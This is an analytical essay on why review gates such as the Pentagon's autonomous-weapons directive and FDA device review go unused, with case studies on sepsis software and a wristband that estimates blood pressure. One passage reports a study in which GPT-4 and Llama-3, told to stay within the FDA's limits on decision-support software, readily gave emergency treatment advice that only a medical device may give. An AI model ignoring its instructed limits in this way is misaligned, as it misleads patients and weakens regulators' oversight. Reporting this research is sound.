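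How much a refusal to answer reveals depends on how likely the department would be to refuse if it had held no reviews. Suppose it would certainly refuse if it had held at least one review, and would refuse with probability *r* if it had held none. Someone who starts at even odds and then hears a refusal should put the chance of at least one review at 1/(1 + *r*). If the department now routinely refuses everyone, *r* is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. If officials would still readily announce a zero, so that *r* is only 0.1, the chance rises to 91%. Nobody outside the department knows *r*, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is worthless as evidence or close to conclusive.

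The repeated, nearly identical wording suggests a routine refusal. But a defence official said in August 2023 that the department had "started that process", which suggests the review was in use, though starting could mean only that a working group was discussing whether a weapon qualifies. The review process was probably in use in some form by late 2023, but it is unknown whether it had approved or refused anything.

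Outsiders lost two other things when the department's answers changed. First, they lost a statement they could check. A leaked approval from 2018 would have proved the 2019 statement false, so the department took a risk in making it, but no leak can contradict "no comment". Second, because the silence began just as the rule became clearer, they lost a way to test whether confusion had kept programme managers from referring weapons. If it had, referrals should have risen after January 2023 even without any new kind of weapon. A published yearly count would have shown whether they did, with almost no effort.

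### Defensive weapons, a ship-killing missile and cheap drones

The exemption for defensive systems partly explains why the review has not been used, and it doesn't imply bad faith. Phalanx guns and Aegis warships had been in service for decades before the directive existed, and its drafters openly excluded such weapons, so nobody had to relabel them to avoid review.

Exempt weapons can still be dangerous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) mentions these errors in its discussion of the wider exemption for networked defence. If the network fails and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save a base from a missile attack that began with jamming, or it could kill a friendly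 crew. Because these weapons are exempt from the senior review, ordinary testing has to address that risk.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is a harder case. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (2014), by John Markoff in the New York Times, describes a 2013 test in which an American bomber released the missile off California. Partway through the flight, the missile broke contact with its operators, then selected one of three ships and struck it. Markoff reported the Pentagon's position that the missile was only semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's research agency and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, declined to explain how the missile selects targets because that information was classified.

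The official label is coherent because an operator who chooses a particular warship has selected the target, even if the missile uses its sensors to find that ship among others. The label would not fit if a crew could send the missile to an area of sea to attack any destroyer it found there, because under the directive a class of ship does not count as a selected target. Outsiders do not know whether the software would allow this.

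The Air Force declared the missile ready for early use on its B-1 bombers in December 2018, about three months before the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed review. The Pentagon's 2019 statement therefore depends partly on a classification that outsiders could not check. The classification may well be right, so this does not prove that the missile was reclassified. An auditor with access to the targeting software and the crew's procedures could probably settle the question in a few days.

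The Replicator programme should have tested the idea that no weapon was eligible for review. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who had signed the revised directive, launched it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) thought the programme might hasten decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which does not rule out that some of them were autonomous weapons.

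The first Replicator weapon the Pentagon named, in May 2024, was the Switchblade 600, a drone that dives into its target. According to Just Security, earlier versions could chase a selected target after losing contact, but operators largely piloted them until the final dive. That is semi-autonomous on any reading, so this part of Replicator would produce no reviews even if everyone involved were honest. The Pentagon kept other parts of the program classified.

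The number of possible candidates has grown since. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the department requested roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027. Operators may still pick the targets for most of the drones this money buys. Even so, the claim that nothing eligible exists is much harder to believe than it was in 2019. Just Security mentions a project called Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis and could eventually meet the definition.

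Observers disagree on whether anyone has fielded such a weapon for general combat. CSIS says no country has achieved full autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence as calling the V2U an autonomous weapon, and reports that it may already find, choose and attack targets without an operator. If CSIS is right, technical difficulty still explains some of the empty record, at least for weapons more advanced than a radar-hunting drone such as Israel's Harpy.

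CSIS also argues that officials look for autonomy in drones and munitions and overlook the software that directs them, even though the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike could soon select targets for hundreds of simple drones that only go where it sends them. An office could then classify every drone as semi-autonomous and the software as not a weapon, so the senior officials would review neither. CSIS wants the definition to cover such software explicitly, which would add to the denominator a kind of project that may currently never come up for classification.

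### Officers who thought the weapons were banned

In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, collected evidence that senior officers misunderstood the rule. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement, but no such policy existed.

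Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said that for lethal force against people, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". He thought that this was well within current policy. Breaking Defense reported the remark and wrongly described human involvement as official policy.

A mistaken belief of this kind can leave a review gate unused, because people don't ask permission for something they think is forbidden. This resembles Friedrich's anticipated reactions, except that the officers expected a refusal that the rule did not require.

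The two cases support different conclusions, though. Pelini worked on shooting down drones, and the directive exempts many weapons of that kind. If the belief stopped Pelini's office from building an automatic defence, the country may have lost a useful weapon, but the office would probably not have had to submit it for review. Murray was talking about attacks on people, which do need review when a machine selects the targets. But a general who did not want such weapons could have said the same thing. An interviewer could have separated restraint from misunderstanding by asking whether Murray would have set the same limit had the policy allowed more.

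Allen believed that "no DOD organization has even tried" to get a weapon through the review, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of its rigour. The proof is weak, since Allen's own evidence suggests that some organisations may not have tried because they thought the weapons were banned. The review's requirements are a better sign of rigour, as a weapon's sponsor must give some of the most senior people in the department evidence on 11 points (14 since 2023).

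The misunderstanding persisted after the 2023 revision, at least outside the department. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still correcting "a number of news reports" that US policy prohibited these weapons.

Officials' stated intentions also now offer less support for the restraint explanation. Early in 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had rejected contract changes removing safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may want the freedom to build such weapons without planning to build them, but after fighting a supplier over that freedom, its officials cannot easily cite a general distaste for the weapons as the reason for an empty review record.

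### The case for a gate that is seldom used

Defenders of the directive can fairly say that the senior review was never meant to be common. Militaries already accept missile defences that fire automatically, and the directive's exemptions leave those to ordinary procedures. The senior review is for unfamiliar weapons, where a mistake could be serious and the cases are few enough for a handful of very busy officials to give each one proper attention. By this account, a dozen reviews a year would be a bad sign, because it would mean either that the department was rushing into new kinds of weapon or that the criteria for review were too broad.

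A usable review at least brings a doubtful weapon to people who can refuse it, which is a good answer to the charge that clearer rules merely make autonomous weapons easier to build. If the old process was so obscure that nobody knew whom to call, a manager with such a weapon had good reason to keep it out of the process. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and managers a "green light", since they would know in advance what they had to do. Paul Scharre, who has long studied and advocated military drones, saw it as "putting in place the mechanics" for holding the reviews at all.

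The 2023 text made the review more usable by requiring a new one only when changes put a weapon substantially outside its earlier approval. Allen had warned in 2022 that engineers constantly retrain machine-learning software, and that requiring a new senior review for every update would make approval, already difficult, impossible. Reviewers can now approve a weapon without having to review it again after every update, although someone close to the programme has to judge what "substantially" means.

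Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, made a different complaint, telling Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". She is correct, and Horowitz agreed that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. If none of these weapons has been built, the directive's text alone cannot be the reason.

If few weapons need review, there would be few reviews, but that is no reason to keep the number secret. Better evidence for this explanation would be a short list of completed reviews, including some refusals or required changes, and a sample of exemption records that prove accurate when checked against the weapons.

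### A weapon that the law did stop

The case of blinding lasers shows that restraint can leave much more evidence. In the early 1990s the US Army was developing the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser to be aimed at enemy sights and sensors. It could blind anyone looking through those sights.

In a legal review published in 1988, the Army's lawyers had concluded that using a laser to blind enemy soldiers would be lawful, because it would not cause unnecessary suffering compared with other permitted weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross and human rights groups led outside opposition to such weapons. In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry adopted a policy against using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. In October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser, and that month governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning blinding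 laser weapons.

The protocol has a loophole much like those in Directive 3000.09. It does not forbid lasers that attack optical equipment and blind somebody incidentally. The Army had always described its laser as a weapon against optics, so the Pentagon could have kept that description and fielded it. Instead, the Pentagon cancelled the laser, which had a prototype and a known hazard, in the month of the ban. Cost or embarrassment may have contributed to the decision. No comparable cancelled project is publicly known for autonomous weapons.

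A new prohibition stopped the laser after reviewers had approved the idea, so the episode reflects better on weapons law than on weapons review. It is very hard to establish how often reviews under Article 36, the treaty rule on new weapons, have led a state to reject or alter a weapon. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a standing procedure, and governments seldom publish the results. Outsiders usually cannot distinguish a weapon rejected inside a ministry from one that nobody proposed.

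Comparing products would also miss some of the effects, because a legal review may change a weapon's instructions without changing its hardware, for example by barring its use in towns.

Legal review, like the senior review, can fail because it never starts. Human Rights Watch recalls the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper scrutiny because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 directive partly addresses this problem by requiring a senior review for an autonomous weapon made by modifying an existing system, even if the original system never needed one, unless the weapon fits an exemption.

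### What Congress may now know

Congress has required the Pentagon to report to it privately since the department stopped answering questions in public. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons.

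Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, listed in a public archive of AI laws as the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, but sensitive parts may go in a classified annex. The section also extends the yearly report to cover legal reviews.

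The duty also applies to "any successor directive," so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renumbering the policy, though it could by widening an exemption. A weapon that officials rule semi-autonomous or defensive needs no waiver and triggers no notice. The records of those rulings would expose a misclassified weapon, but the waiver law does not require the department to send them to Congress.

That gap matters more because the rule is being revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and, elsewhere, for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary. DefenseScoop reported that he feared weaker safeguards and hurried reviews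 would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might cause such accidents by manipulating badly tested weapons.

The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no revised directive is publicly known, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a timetable for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, due to begin work by October 2027, but does not mention a new version of the directive. The department may have missed its deadline, or it may have finished a text without releasing it. The committees should know which, because the department must still notify them of changes.

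There are no public reports of an approval, refusal or waiver under the directive. Just Security wrote in July that it knew of no report that the US military had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no direct Pentagon statement that the military had not. The first waiver notice under section 1061 would go to the committees, and the public might learn of it only if a member disclosed the unclassified part.

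Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Those weapons may leave the selection to an operator, so this does not show that anyone skipped a senior review. But it is a reason not to assume that a written requirement was met because nobody reported otherwise.

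The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would write the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer narrow the criteria that trigger a review by reissuing its own directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records would cover both reviewed and unreviewed weapons, so investigators could look for harm from those exempt from review. The draft would give much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

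## Comparing reviewed and unreviewed products: medical software

Researchers can compare reviewed and unreviewed products in medical software, but not in autonomous weapons. Some makers take their medical software through FDA review, while others sell unreviewed products that do much the same job. The comparison can cover what the products do, what their makers claim for them and how well they work.

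If an unreviewed product has the same functions as a reviewed one, someone has built the kind of product the gate covers, so there was something to review. If the two differ only in their claims, the maker may have changed the product's classification by rewording its label. Comparing their performance can help show whether review benefited patients, but performance is much harder to compare fairly.

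### How software and tests stay outside the gate

The law that took some health software out of the FDA's reach in 2016 was the 21st Century Cures Act. Its most important exclusion for hospitals is clinical decision support, software that helps a clinician decide what to do for a patient. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

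- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or published guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

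Congress also allowed the health secretary to return a piece of software to FDA control, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The FDA can also exempt products without Congress, through what it calls enforcement discretion. It accepts that a product may legally be a device but announces that it does not intend to enforce the device rules for products of that kind. The agency can reverse such a policy more easily than Congress can amend a statute. While the policy is in effect, makers need not submit or register anything, so nobody has a list of the products.

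General wellness products rely on both kinds of exemption. The Cures Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that wellness hardware, and software that links healthy habits to a chronic disease, depend on enforcement discretion. All of these products must be low risk, so they cannot be invasive or implanted, or use technology that could endanger people without specific controls.

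Laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, are outside FDA review because of a court ruling. For decades the FDA held that these tests were devices but mostly did not enforce its device rules on them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy over four years. On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the tests are professional services and not devices, and the FDA withdrew it that September. A laboratory can therefore build a test for its own use without the FDA's permission, which a company would still need to sell an equivalent test kit to many laboratories. Separate federal rules govern the quality of the laboratory's work.

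Laboratory tests have also produced one of the fairest comparisons of reviewed and unreviewed products. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS Testing* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) used nearly 7,000 results from a scheme that sends laboratories samples with known answers. Both the FDA-approved tests for these cancer mutations and the laboratories' own tests were more than 97% accurate. However, more than 60% of the laboratories using an approved test had modified it, so many of the "reviewed" tests were no longer quite what the FDA had reviewed. The result is reassuring about well-understood tests in laboratories that take part in quality schemes, but it is weak evidence about a novel test that only one laboratory offers, since there is nothing to compare that test with.

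### Two sepsis scores

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that mortality rises 4% for each hour treatment is delayed, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis early. The FDA never reviewed one widely used product, but it reviewed another through its De Novo pathway.

The unreviewed product is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and that hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which the hospitals in the study recalculated every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which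 staff get an alert.

Andrew Wong had already led the best-known outside test of that first version, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The team analysed 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

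At the alert level the hospital used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. An alert could do most good for patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly, but the patients in this group whom the model flagged made up only 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital is supposed to do before relying on the model. The study also covered only one hospital, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

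The reviewed product is Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis. The FDA (2024) authorised it on 2 April 2024, eleven months after receiving the request, and placed it in the moderate-risk class. MedTech Dive reported that it was the first AI sepsis tool the agency had authorised, and that it combines 22 measurements, such as breathing rate and white blood cell count, to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours. Under the FDA's definition of this new type of device, given in RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN230036*, it must not be the only basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis.

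Prenosis had to show that its software had an AUC above 0.75. *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's data by the consultancy Innolitics, reports an AUC of 0.81 or 0.84 in a validation study of 746 patients, depending on how the study combined three physicians' judgements of who had sepsis.

The comparison through 2021 appears to clearly favor review, but in 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train further on its own past patients. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, after local training at each.

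| | Epic version 1 | Epic version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review before sale | No | No | Yes, De Novo |
| AUC | 0.63 in the 2021 study; 0.65 to 0.84 in the 2026 study | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.81 or 0.84 |
| Patients in the test | All hospital inpatients (2021); all emergency and hospital patients (2026) | All emergency and hospital patients | Patients already suspected of sepsis |
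| Who published the result | Outside researchers, after hospitals had adopted it | Outside researchers, after hospitals had adopted it | The FDA, from the maker's study |

The unreviewed second version looks at least as good as the reviewed product on these figures, largely because the tests included different patients. ImmunoScore is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, so it has to tell apart people who all look ill. Epic's model scores everyone, including people with minor problems such as a sprained ankle, who are easier to give a low score. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model had its best AUC, half the patients left within about five hours. The 2026 study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they developed within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

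The share of alerts that prove correct depends even more on how common sepsis is among the patients. When Michigan set version 2 to catch 60% of cases, the model also flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. About 4% of the patients had sepsis, so only 13% of those flagged had it. If 20% had sepsis and the error rates stayed the same, about 47% of those flagged would have it.

A fair test would run both products on the same patients at the same moments, using one definition of sepsis, and compare how soon patients were treated and whether they survived. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Even then, it would cover only two products, whose makers had different reasons for their choices about FDA review. Prenosis was a small company that could use an FDA authorisation to win over hospitals, whereas Epic already supplied hospitals' record systems.

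The comparison supports a narrower conclusion about when people learned how well each product worked. Prenosis had to produce evidence before it could sell its product. Hospitals had been using the first version of Epic's model for about three years before the best-known outside test appeared, and many did not react to the results. Epic told the researchers that by August 2025 its second version was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The second version performed better than the first at every site in the 2026 study. An FDA review of the first version would probably have exposed the problem sooner, at least if Epic had tested it at several hospitals, though it might not have made the model more accurate.

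The pair also shows that eligible products existed, so a lack of sepsis software can't explain why the FDA authorised none before 2024. In September 2022, FDA guidance listed software that predicts sepsis among the tools the agency regarded as devices, TechTarget reported at the time. Nearly three years later, hundreds of hospitals were running such software without FDA review. This does not prove that Epic evaded review. Its first model came out four years before the guidance, FDA guidance is not binding, and the company may have had legal advice that the hospital's doctors, not the software, make the decisions.

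### The decision support rule, tightened and then loosened

The FDA has to interpret when software supports a clinician and when it directs one, and it has made that standard both looser and stricter over time. *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes how the final guidance of September 2022 exempted much less software than a 2019 draft. The FDA's slides from the time confirm that it had dropped the enforcement discretion proposed in the draft.

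Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a consultancy's transcript, preserves the 2022 text. Under that text, software that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a specific disease, failed the third condition and was a device. So was software for urgent decisions. The FDA's reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without thinking than one item from a list, and that in an emergency they have no time to question either.

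Developers objected that the rule made them build in "artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by the law firm Covington. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, thought parts of the guidance had no basis in the statute.

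If the complaint about artificial choice is accurate, it describes a mild form of project avoidance. A developer adds two inferior drugs to the screen so the product no longer needs review, and the patient is no safer and possibly a little less safe. Comparing products from before and after the rule change could test this. If lists of options shrink to single answers, developers had included many of the extra options to avoid review.

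The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Some software for clinicians changed status:

| Software | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments, with the basis explained | Not a device | Not a device |
| One recommended antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Device | Device rules not enforced if only one answer is clinically appropriate |
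| Long-term risk of heart disease, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device | Device rules not enforced if a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |
| Analysis of a scan | Device | Device |

A heart-risk score that needed FDA review in December 2025 could go on sale without review in January 2026, with no change to its code. Submissions for such software may now fall even if developers build as much of it as before. In that case, the fall would not be evidence of restraint.

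*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner, said this guidance and the new wellness guidance aimed to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The two lawyers thought it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment. Commenters might have argued for keeping the old position on single outputs. The 2022 guidance said that automation bias may be more likely with a single output. The new guidance omits that sentence and gives no evidence that clinicians have become more sceptical.

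In the FDA's defence, the fourth condition still requires software to show the basis for its output well enough for a clinician to check it, and the agency now considers urgency under that condition. A doctor choosing a blood pressure drug at a routine appointment has time to disagree with the computer. Whether busy doctors use that time is an empirical question. At a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff said they had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate that they do.

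The developer is also the first to judge whether only one answer is clinically appropriate. This is awkward because the product's selling point may be that it can find the one right answer where doctors would see several.

Sepsis alarms are still devices under the new text, but the change does not settle the status of products like Epic's and leaves more room for argument. At the March briefing, FDA staff said that software predicting a harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the fourth condition, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. A vendor could switch off the alarm, show the sepsis score on the patient's chart instead, and argue that doctors have time to consider it. The FDA might well disagree, but it would have to look at the product first.

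### Blood pressure on a wristband

WHOOP sells a screenless wristband that tracks sleep and exercise. By May 2025 it was offering Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the wearer calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, and the software then uses heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP had FDA clearance for its electrocardiogram feature but not for Blood Pressure Insights, which the company considered a wellness feature.

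The FDA's warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), relies on a comparison between WHOOP's blood pressure feature and products the agency had already cleared. These included some whose labels never mention diagnosis, because a blood pressure reading is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. WHOOP's feature produced the same kind of reading, so in the agency's view it had the same intended use, even with the company's disclaimers. The FDA had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension despite those disclaimers, and WHOOP had advertised its insights as "medical-grade".

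The FDA also wrote in the letter that the feature would have needed review even if it were purely for wellness, because "Providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function." A falsely low reading could reassure somebody with hypertension, which often has no symptoms. If their doctor then measured a high reading, both might attribute it to nerves. The patient would then be treated late or never, and could have a stroke.

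WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*). The company argued that the feature helped people understand their bodies and did not diagnose anything, and that wearables commonly report such measurements without clearance. It had built its model on data from over 32,000 nights of sleep by more than 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. Some lawyers also thought the FDA had gone too far. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the letter aggressive and pointed out that weeks earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a House committee he would like all Americans to use wearables, including WHOOP's.

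On 6 January 2026, six months after the letter, the FDA revised its wellness guidance. One new example is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. It counts as low risk if its readings are validated and its maker does not suggest medical use. The agency closed the case on 17 June. Its closing letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), gives two reasons for not enforcing the rules: WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and the FDA had updated its guidance.

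The FDA cited changes to both the product and the rule, but its 2025 letter suggests that the case could not have closed without the rule change. The FDA had objected to blood pressure estimation itself, however WHOOP described it, so new labels could not have met the objection. SGB Media's account gives no reason to think WHOOP stopped estimating blood pressure. Unless it did, the case could close only because the FDA had changed its view of what counts as low risk.

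This is a narrowed definition. The FDA changed the rule while WHOOP was refusing to comply with it, and the new example closely resembles WHOOP's product. The Congressional Research Service describes the revision as somewhat expanding the range of products that qualify as wellness. FDA staff said at a public briefing that it was a clarification and left the basic policy unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 letter. This doesn't show that the FDA acted for WHOOP's sake. The health secretary's enthusiasm for wearables would also have pushed the agency toward the change, and other companies stood to gain from it.

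The case for the new policy is reasonable. An optical sensor cannot injure anyone, the FDA has gained experience with such products, and a wristband that suggests seeing a doctor may detect hypertension in people who would never have bought a cuff. The accuracy of the readings therefore matters a great deal, but FDA staff said at the briefing that there are no specific requirements for validation. A maker can do its own testing and need not publish the results, though the agency may ask for a summary.

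The best argument against the new policy comes from the FDA's own 2025 letter, which described a danger caused by incorrect numbers. An incorrect number reassures users just as much when it comes from a wellness product. The agency has not publicly explained why that danger no longer requires a review.

The new limits mostly concern wording. A wristband may tell its wearer that their resting heart rate has been high and that they should see a doctor. It may send this alert at exactly 100 beats a minute, the accepted clinical threshold for an abnormally fast heart rate, as long as it doesn't display the threshold or name the condition. A product that did both would be a medical device, even though it would run the same software and be wrong just as often. In *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), Covington expects some of the guidance's ambiguities to be difficult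 in practice.

Sorting products this way also leaves researchers with less information. Makers of low-risk wellness products do not have to register them or report injuries to the FDA. If blood pressure wristbands do mislead people, the agency no longer requires the reports that would reveal it. A lack of reported harm a few years from now would therefore not show that the 2026 decision was right, though somebody could cite it as proof.

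### Language models that act like devices

General-purpose chatbots are a harder case because their makers can say they are not meant for medicine. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested two then-popular models, GPT-4 and Llama-3. They gave the models the FDA's criteria for decision support software that does not count as a medical device, told them to stay within those criteria, and then described patients. Both models readily gave advice that only a medical device may give, including specific instructions in emergencies.

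The study shows that products nobody had reviewed as devices performed this function. When it appeared in March 2025, the FDA had not authorised any large language model for decision support. The study does not measure how often chatbots do this in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to provoke such answers and the models are now several generations old.

The FDA does authorise other AI in large numbers. Its list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, well over 90% of them cleared through the 510(k) route. Most analyse medical images, a function that the Cures Act expressly keeps within the definition of a device. Because the list is so long, the language models' absence from it is more informative than the Pentagon's silence. The absence can't be explained by a review process that nobody knows how to use, although the 510(k) route suits a product with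 one narrow function much better than a chatbot that will discuss anything.

Intended use explains much of the gap. In its letter to WHOOP, the FDA relied on a regulation under which a product's design can show its intended use, whatever the maker says. If the agency applied that reasoning strictly to chatbots, a model that reliably gives emergency treatment advice would be hard to exclude from the definition of a medical device. But the agency would then have to regulate a product that also writes poems and computer code, and search engines have provided medical information for decades without being classified as devices.

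Whether software is exempt also depends on who uses it. Software that gives recommendations to patients fails the third condition of the decision support exclusion, so the same answer could be a device function when a patient reads it but exempt when a doctor does. At the March 2026 briefing, FDA staff said that software built on a language model may meet the fourth condition if it lets a clinician check the basis for its recommendations. They did not say how a clinician should do this when the model's stated explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new wellness guidance does not specifically address AI products, which leaves developers of wellness chatbots with little guidance.

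### Claims and recalls among reviewed devices

The reviewed products in this comparison need checking too, because a product can pass review as one thing and be sold as another. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) reviewed software that makers presented as using AI or machine learning. They compared the marketing of 119 devices with the summaries the FDA published when it cleared them. For 15 devices (13%), the marketing did not match the clearance, and another 8 (7%) were debatable. Typically, the maker advertised AI that the FDA's summary did not mention.

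Such a mismatch could mean that the advertising is true and the device contains a feature the FDA may never have examined, or that the maker is exaggerating, which is bad for buyers but adds no unreviewed hazard. Someone would have to inspect the software, not just the marketing material, to tell which. A true claim could also describe a feature added after clearance, since manufacturers often decide for themselves that a modified device needs no new submission.

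One way to compare the review routes is to count recalls. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked at 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 21 (19%) went through premarket approval, the strictest route. Another 80 (71%) went through the 510(k) route, which usually requires no clinical trial, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review.

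The study did not report how many devices had taken each route, so these figures cannot show whether devices cleared through 510(k) are more likely to be recalled. Critics still often cite them as evidence that the route lets dangerous devices through. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year through 510(k) and grants premarket approval to a few dozen new ones. If there were 50 cleared devices for every approved one, the approved devices would have been about 13 times as likely to have a serious recall. That would not show that premarket approval is harmful, because the devices that need it, such as heart valves, are more dangerous to begin with.

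The study is much stronger evidence about classification. The FDA had put these 80 devices on a route meant for moderate risks, then judged when they failed that they could kill or seriously injure people. Automated external defibrillators, which restart the heart, were prominent among them. To find out whether stricter review would have prevented the failures, researchers need to study devices that changed route but otherwise stayed much the same. A few studies have followed devices that the FDA moved to a lighter class.

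## Comparing successive versions of AI companies' safety thresholds

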